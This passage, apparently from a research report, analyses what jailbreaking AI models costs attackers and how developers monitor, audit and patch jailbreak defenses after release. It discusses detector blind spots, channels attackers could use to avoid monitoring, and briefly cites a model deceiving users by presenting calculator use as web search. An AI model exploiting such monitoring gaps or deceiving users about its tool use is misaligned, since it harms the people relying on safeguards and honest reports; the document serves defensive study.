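| Average cost per random find | $58 | $278 | Over $14,000 |
| Estimated cost to an attacker who screens attacks first | $102–$206 | $307–$581 | Over $14,200 |
| Estimated cost without screening | $719–$954 | $1,900–$6,200 | Over $14,200 |

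The ranges in the last two rows cover different subjects but leave out biology, where none of the attacks was universal against Grok or Gemini either. Those rows assume an attacker who tries the random attacks one by one and stops after confirming that one is reliable. The averages divide the amount spent by the number of finds. The two methods can give very different costs. For cyberattacks on Grok, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a cost of $24, while the estimate for an attacker who screens first is $206.

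#### How to read the $14,200

The figure for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and Sol, is a lower limit on the cost of breaking them, because no attack in this test broke either one. With no successful attacks, the cost formula would divide by zero, so Timm and colleagues used a value of about three, the largest number of successes that the rule of three allows when a search finds none. Doubling the number of failed attacks would roughly double the limit, even if the models hadn't changed. Both models have the same limit, so it can't show which is harder to break.

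Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because they would have been too expensive to run across so many combinations and requests. They acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. We can therefore infer little from the limit about the attackers most likely to succeed against Fable 5 or Sol.

The dollar figures cover what the model's provider charges for queries and assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. An attacker without them would also have to spend time building them. An expert's time costs money too, but an expert can need far fewer queries. Against Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. Against Gemini, it was 46% compared with 2%.

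The automatic judges may have missed some successful attacks. In a check against human ratings, they missed 23.6% of successful replies. If they miss the same share everywhere, an attack that works on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. The check can't show how often the judges miss successes on the strongest models, because the 200 replies sampled from two earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models contained no successful jailbreaks.

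The ranking of models is more reliable than the dollar estimates. It stayed the same when the researchers changed the settings of their cost formula, and the expert did best on the same models and subjects where random search had done best. A buyer choosing between models could reasonably use the ranking even while doubting every dollar estimate. But a ranking based on fixed attacks might change if attackers could adapt to each model.

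OpenAI and Google have since released newer models. To estimate attackers' effort from Gray Swan's single-attempt break rates for these models, one would need to know how much work each attempt takes and how much success on one request helps with the next.

### How long experts take

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, measures how long expert red-teamers take to jailbreak a system. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. For one system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known method that worked on 98% of requests about biological misuse. For another system, released six months later, the same task took over seven hours and required a new method, which worked on 89% of requests.

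That is a roughly fortyfold increase in effort, even though both systems eventually broke. Success rates alone would have made them look almost equally weak. The institute expects a novice to take far longer than seven hours to develop such an attack, but gives no estimate.

Seven hours is also far less than the 4,720 hours spent in Anthropic's bounty. The systems may have differed in strength, but the attackers also differed in skill. Under the constant-rate model, an attacker who needs seven hours on average to break a system has a 98% chance of breaking it within 26 hours, which is how long a typical participant spent on the prototype. So either the prototype was much harder to break than the institute's second system, or nobody that skilled worked on it for long. We can't tell which from the number of hours.

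Protection in one subject doesn't imply protection in another. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies reports that a jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours, while one for other harmful content took ten minutes. Companies concentrate their strongest safeguards on a few subjects. Davies also found that a model's capability was only weakly related to how well it resisted jailbreaks ($R^2=0.097$, so differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation). Developers therefore can't expect jailbreaks to take more effort just because their models become more capable.

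Attackers can also choose which model to attack. If Grok and Fable 5 could give the same dangerous help, an attacker would need only enough effort to break Grok, however strong Fable 5's safeguards were. A strong defense still protects any capabilities that models with weaker defenses lack.

### One published method

All these figures measure the effort needed to find a jailbreak, but using one that somebody else has found can take almost no effort. Suppose finding a universal jailbreak takes 1,570 hours and the finder posts it online, where 1,000 people each spend 15 minutes learning to use it. The average effort per attacker is then less than two hours.

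When attackers share the jailbreaks they find, the number of people searching matters as much as how long each of them takes. If 1,000 hobbyists each spent an hour a week attacking a system that takes an average of 1,570 hours to jailbreak, one of them would succeed after about 11 days on average, when each had spent less than two hours.

*Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's study of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reports how long it took to jailbreak the model. The model refused every undisguised harmful request, but a public jailbreak written for its predecessor succeeded on every request and took about 15 minutes of work to use. Two other attacks took 45 and 150 minutes to develop and succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept almost all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the attacker didn't have to accept worse answers.

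Published prompts don't always work well. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies to be less effective because companies block prompts that circulate widely, so they adapted the underlying ideas. Reusing a published attack may therefore take some skill when the developer watches for published prompts, but someone who knows that an approach has worked can skip most of the search for an attack.

An estimate of attackers' effort is more informative if it separates the effort of finding a jailbreak from the effort of using it. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), a severity scale proposed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, covers how easy a jailbreak is to deploy, how much capability it gives the attacker, and how widely it works. A jailbreak that took experts hundreds of hours to find could still score high for ease of use.

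The effect of discovering a jailbreak also depends on whom the finder tells. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. A bounty gives finders a way to report jailbreaks and a reason to do so. If people have already downloaded a model, like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a report doesn't help because the developer can't change their copies, and the published method will keep working on them.

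## Checking and repairing a defense with data from deployment

A company that runs its own model can keep checking a defense after release. Before release, it writes down the success rate it expects and the linking assumption behind that forecast. Afterward, reviewers label a sample of real conversations to measure the actual rate. If the two rates differ by more than chance allows, either the linking assumption was wrong or someone measured one of the rates badly.

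### Comparing a forecast with live traffic

OpenAI has tried this for misbehavior in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted misbehavior in 20 categories, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, the same grader scored real conversations with the new model. The study covers four GPT-5 models and about 1.3 million conversations.

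The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate, but for GPT-5.4 they did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The worst forecast was for how often a model would use the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product. Changes in what users asked mattered less, and alone would have caused errors of no more than about 2.5-fold. The reverse could easily be true for jailbreaks, because attackers have a reason to change what they send. Williams and colleagues also note that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to show up in a simulation of one million.

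False alarms are much easier to check, since harmless prompts are plentiful. In *Beyond AUROC* (2026), Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues set the thresholds of several jailbreak detectors so that each flagged 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. One detector then flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model it protected. Resetting the thresholds on real traffic brought false alarms closer to 5%, but the detectors then missed a large share of the attacks in some families.

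### The mean-residual test

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, turn this kind of comparison into a formal test. They start with a cheap judge, which scores every reply, and an expensive one, which they treat as correct. On a small sample with both scores, they fit a function $f$ that predicts the expensive score $Y$ from the cheap score $S$ and other features $X$, such as the length of the reply. In a new setting $\pi'$, the predictions are right on average only if

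$$\mathrm{E}_{\pi'}\big[Y-f(S,X)\big]=0.$$

The quantity in brackets is the residual. To test the condition, they collect expensive labels for a small sample from the new setting (they recommend 50 to 200) and check whether the average residual differs from zero by more than chance would explain. If it does, they either refit $f$ on data from the new setting or report no figure.

Landesberg and Narayan tried this on 4,961 chatbot prompts. Both judges were language models, and quality was scored from 0 to 1. A function fitted on one Llama model passed the test for a rerun of that model, for a larger model and for a changed system prompt. It failed for an adversarial version that gave deliberately confusing, low-quality replies, where the average residual was −0.31, meaning that the predictions overstated quality. They still trusted the ranking of the five systems, but not the estimated quality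 of the adversarial one.

They didn't apply the test to jailbreaks, so what follows extends their work. $Y$ would be 1 if an expert finds that an attack succeeded and 0 if not, and $f$ would be the forecast of $Y$ based on the automatic judge's score and the tactic family. The test would require a random sample of all attacks after release, including those that nothing flagged.

The sample would also have to be much larger. A shift of 0.31 is obvious in 100 labels, but jailbreak success rates are often near 1%. Reviewers would need to label about 1,000 attacks to have an 80% chance of noticing that the true rate is 2% when the forecast was 1%. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, a random sample would need about a million conversations to contain 1,000 attacks.

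An average can also hide errors that cancel. If the forecast is five points too high for role-play and five points too low for persuasion, and both are equally common, the average residual is zero. The forecast then passes the test but goes wrong as soon as attackers move to persuasion. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking residuals separately in ten bands. A developer could do the same for each tactic family, but would need many more labels.

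### Successful attacks that leave no record

A harder problem is that defenders mostly see the attacks they catch. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that epidemiologists have the same difficulty. The number of recorded cases depends on how many people are infected and on what share of infections doctors detect, and epidemiologists can't separate the two by collecting more records of the same kind.

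Suppose a company logs every attack it blocks, and later scans the model's replies for successes it missed. In March, the scan recognizes 80% of successful attacks. In April, a new tactic produces 150 successes, of which the scan recognizes only 10%. The numbers are invented:

| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Blocked | 900 | 800 |
| Successful | 100 | 200 |
| Successes the scan recognizes | 80 | 55 |
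| True success rate | 10% | 20% |
| Success rate in the company's records | 8.2% | 6.4% |

The company would conclude that its defense had improved in the month when its failure rate doubled. It couldn't discover the mistake from its records, because the scan would report 55 successes whether it had recognized all of 55 or a tenth of 550.

### Finding what the records miss

The most direct remedy is a random audit, in which reviewers read a sample of conversations whether or not anything flagged them. A conversation that uses a new tactic is then as likely to be sampled as one that uses an old tactic. But successful attacks are rare. If the 145 unrecognized successes in April were spread over a million conversations, a random sample of 10,000 would contain one or two on average, and none 23% of the time.

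Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations where failures are more likely and correcting for this afterwards. If the most suspicious 1% of conversations contain 80% of the hidden successes, reading half of that 1% would turn up about 58 of them. The 29 successes outside that 1% would be the attacks that least resemble anything the company knows. They would be scattered among 990,000 ordinary-looking conversations, and reading 5,000 of those would probably reveal none.

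Privacy rules also leave gaps in deployment data. The OpenAI study used only conversations from people who allow such use, and it left out temporary chats, enterprise accounts and API traffic. An attacker could use one of those channels to stay out of the data.

#### A second detector

Adding a second detector helps if it misses different attacks than the first. The second detector from Piet and colleagues, which tries a suspected jailbreak on other harmful requests, caught 75% of the successful jailbreaks that their main detector missed. On two kinds of automated attack absent from the training data, it caught 51% and 79% of the successful attacks, while the main detector caught 10% and 14%.

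Comparing the results of two detectors also gives an estimate of how many successful attacks both missed. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. Suppose one detector finds 60 successful attacks, the other finds 50, and 30 of these are found by both. The second detector found half of the attacks that the first one found, so it probably found about half of all successful attacks. The estimated total is then 100, and 20 of those escaped both detectors.

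This works only if the detectors' mistakes are unrelated. If another 100 successful attacks used a tactic that neither detector can recognize, the estimate would still be 100 when the true number was 200. Piet and colleagues' second detector has such a blind spot because it examines a prompt only after a standard moderation filter has flagged the reply as harmful.

#### Signs of an unknown source

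It is also possible to test whether attacks still come from known methods without learning which ones succeeded. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, compare the model's internal activations for each incoming attack prompt $x$ with those for earlier prompts from each known method $k$. The value $p_k(x)$ is roughly the share of the earlier prompts that were at least as unusual for that method as $x$ is. After prompt number $t$, their detector calculates

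$$C_t=\min_k\;\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=t-9}^{t}-\log p_k(x_i).$$

A high value means that even the closest known method is a poor fit for the last ten prompts. The detector raises an alarm after three high values in a row.

The detector caught 46% of unseen sources, and a variant that accumulates evidence over the whole stream caught 65%. Adding either one to an existing filter raised interception of the originally successful jailbreaks by 7 to 10 percentage points. But the method assumes a stream of attack prompts that come from one source for a while. Real traffic is mostly harmless and mixes many attackers, so a company would first have to sort it, perhaps by account. An attacker who succeeds within two or three prompts also gives the detector very little evidence.

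#### Reports from outside

Companies learn much about their defenses' failures from other people. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, collect new attacks from customers, red-team exercises, research papers and security forums. In one example, a bank notices that the filter has let through requests for help with gambling. A competing system that relies on an automatic alarm never reacted to two kinds of misinformation, because the text looked ordinary. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) automates part of this work by regularly searching for new jailbreak datasets and papers, for example every week or month.

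Outside reports cover only methods that somebody is willing to reveal. An attacker who wants to keep using a working method won't report it, so a company can't conclude from a lack of reports that its defense is holding.

### Retraining as attacks change

*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes how attackers learn from each failed attempt while a typical defense retains nothing from the attacks it meets. The effect is visible in the fixed detector that Piet and colleagues trained, which missed a growing share of attacks.

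They then retrained the detector every week, using its own verdicts on the past week's prompts as labels. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, the share of jailbreaks caught over the whole period rose from 95.8% to 99.7%. Retraining with correct human labels did no better.

This worked because the jailbreaks in the data changed slowly. The detector still recognized most of each week's new ones, and learned enough from them to recognize the next week's. When Piet and colleagues started with one week of human labels instead of a month and retrained the detector on its own labels only monthly, it caught 95.6% of jailbreaks at a slightly looser threshold. It caught 95.5% without any retraining and 99.8% when retrained on correct labels. If a detector labels a new jailbreak as harmless, retraining on that label makes it more likely to let similar jailbreaks through.

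Keeping up with gradual change is also different from resisting deliberate evasion. *REPLICANT* (2026) measured both for malware detectors over three years. Retraining on new samples kept accuracy highest, but deliberate evasion still succeeded 88% to 98% of the time. Training against evasion brought its success rate close to zero, but those detectors performed poorly as ordinary software and malware changed. The paper's own method did well on both. If jailbreak detectors behave similarly, a good score on last month's traffic is weak evidence that this month's version will resist an attacker who is probing it. Retraining can also repeat the same cycle without lasting improvement, as in the earlier example with two tactic families.

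A repair can also create new gaps. Some detectors judge a prompt by comparing it with a stored set of example attacks. When Tehabsim and colleagues changed those examples to improve coverage of one attack family, coverage of other families sometimes fell. Developers therefore need to rerun the old attacks after every update.

### Blocking a tactic from a few examples

Retraining can start from very little data. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed accepting that some jailbreaks will get through and blocking each new kind as soon as it appears. For each of six jailbreak tactics, the researchers took a single successful example, had a language model write up to 1,000 variations on it, and retrained a filter on the variations together with harmless prompts.

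The attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks of the same kind, and more than 15 on altered versions, such as gradual persuasion with encoded messages. Most of the reduction came from the generated variations. Attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average without them and about 1.3% with them.

Of every 1,000 attacks that would have worked before the repair, about four would still succeed if they were of the same kind, compared with about 64 if they were altered. Peng and colleagues also chose the alterations in advance, whereas a real attacker could keep trying alterations until one worked. They accept that people who know about the technique may find ways around it. They assume that the company finds out afterwards which jailbreaks succeeded. They write that monitoring is most likely to provide this information if most people who discover jailbreaks mean well and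 use methods similar to those of malicious users.

Sangfor now repairs its commercial filter in a similar way. For each confirmed threat, its system writes about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples, discards the unsuitable ones and retrains the filter on the rest along with all earlier data. It releases the new version only if the filter scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any old one. Between April and June 2026, it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats this way. The exception was an attack in a language for which the system couldn't write good examples.

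Each repair took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. The filter also scored between 92 and 97 on attacks rebuilt from published papers, which suggests it had learned more than the details of Sangfor's traffic.

Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, and the system handles only single requests and single exchanges. Passing the company's test for a threat is also weaker evidence than withstanding attackers who try to get around the repair. The 16 hours start when staff confirm the threat, and by then the attack may have been working for weeks. Automating the confirmation would save time, but Ming and colleagues have a person do it because an attacker could otherwise feed the system misleading examples.

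### What fast repair lets a developer claim

A developer who can repair a defense doesn't have to claim that it will hold against every new attack. The claim can be that each new method works only briefly, so that the total harm stays small. Suppose $\lambda$ new working methods appear each year. Each one stays undetected for $T_d$ days, takes another $T_p$ days to patch, and gives attackers $s$ successes a day until then. The expected number of successes per year is

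$$\lambda\,s\,(T_d+T_p).$$

If 12 new methods appear each year, each succeeds 50 times a day, and each takes ten days to detect and three more to patch, there are 7,800 successful attacks a year. Patching in one day reduces the total to 6,600, while detecting in three days reduces it to 3,600. In this example, faster retraining of the kind Sangfor achieved would help less than detecting attacks sooner.

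The claim still needs the linking assumption that the company will find and fix future methods as quickly as past ones. Its records will make detection look faster than it is, because they leave out methods the company hasn't found. If it found ten methods after an average of five days, but an eleventh has been working unnoticed for 200 days, the true average is already about 23 days.

#### Harms that a patch can't undo

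Peng and colleagues expect rapid response to work best when each failure does little damage. Spam and petty fraud fit this description, because most of the harm comes from repetition and a patch stops further repetition. Rapid response may also work for misuse that needs a long series of exchanges, which the company has time to interrupt.

Patching jailbreaks after they appear is inadequate when a single answer can do great harm, because a patch can't undo an explanation of how to make a weapon that the model has already given. Suppose that new jailbreaks work for a total of 48 days a year before they are patched, and that on each of those days there is a one-in-1,000 chance that somebody able to build the weapon uses one. The chance of at least one such use in a year is nearly 5%. Halving the response time would reduce it to about 2.4%, which may still be far too high. For such harms, the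 defense has to stop the first serious attempt. Peng and colleagues add that a lot depends on whether attackers try a new jailbreak on minor requests first, since that would give the company some warning.

#### Models that people have downloaded

The developer of a model whose weights people have downloaded can't do any of this. Piet and colleagues assume a defender who receives every prompt and can replace the detector at any time. This developer receives no prompts to audit from the downloaded copies and can't install a new filter on other people's computers.

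A company that offers the model as an online service can put a filter in front of it and keep the filter up to date, but this protects only the service. An attacker can run a private copy without the filter. Publishing a corrected version doesn't help, because the attacker can keep the old one. Any protection against such an attacker has to be in the weights on the day of release and withstand every method people invent for as long as copies exist.
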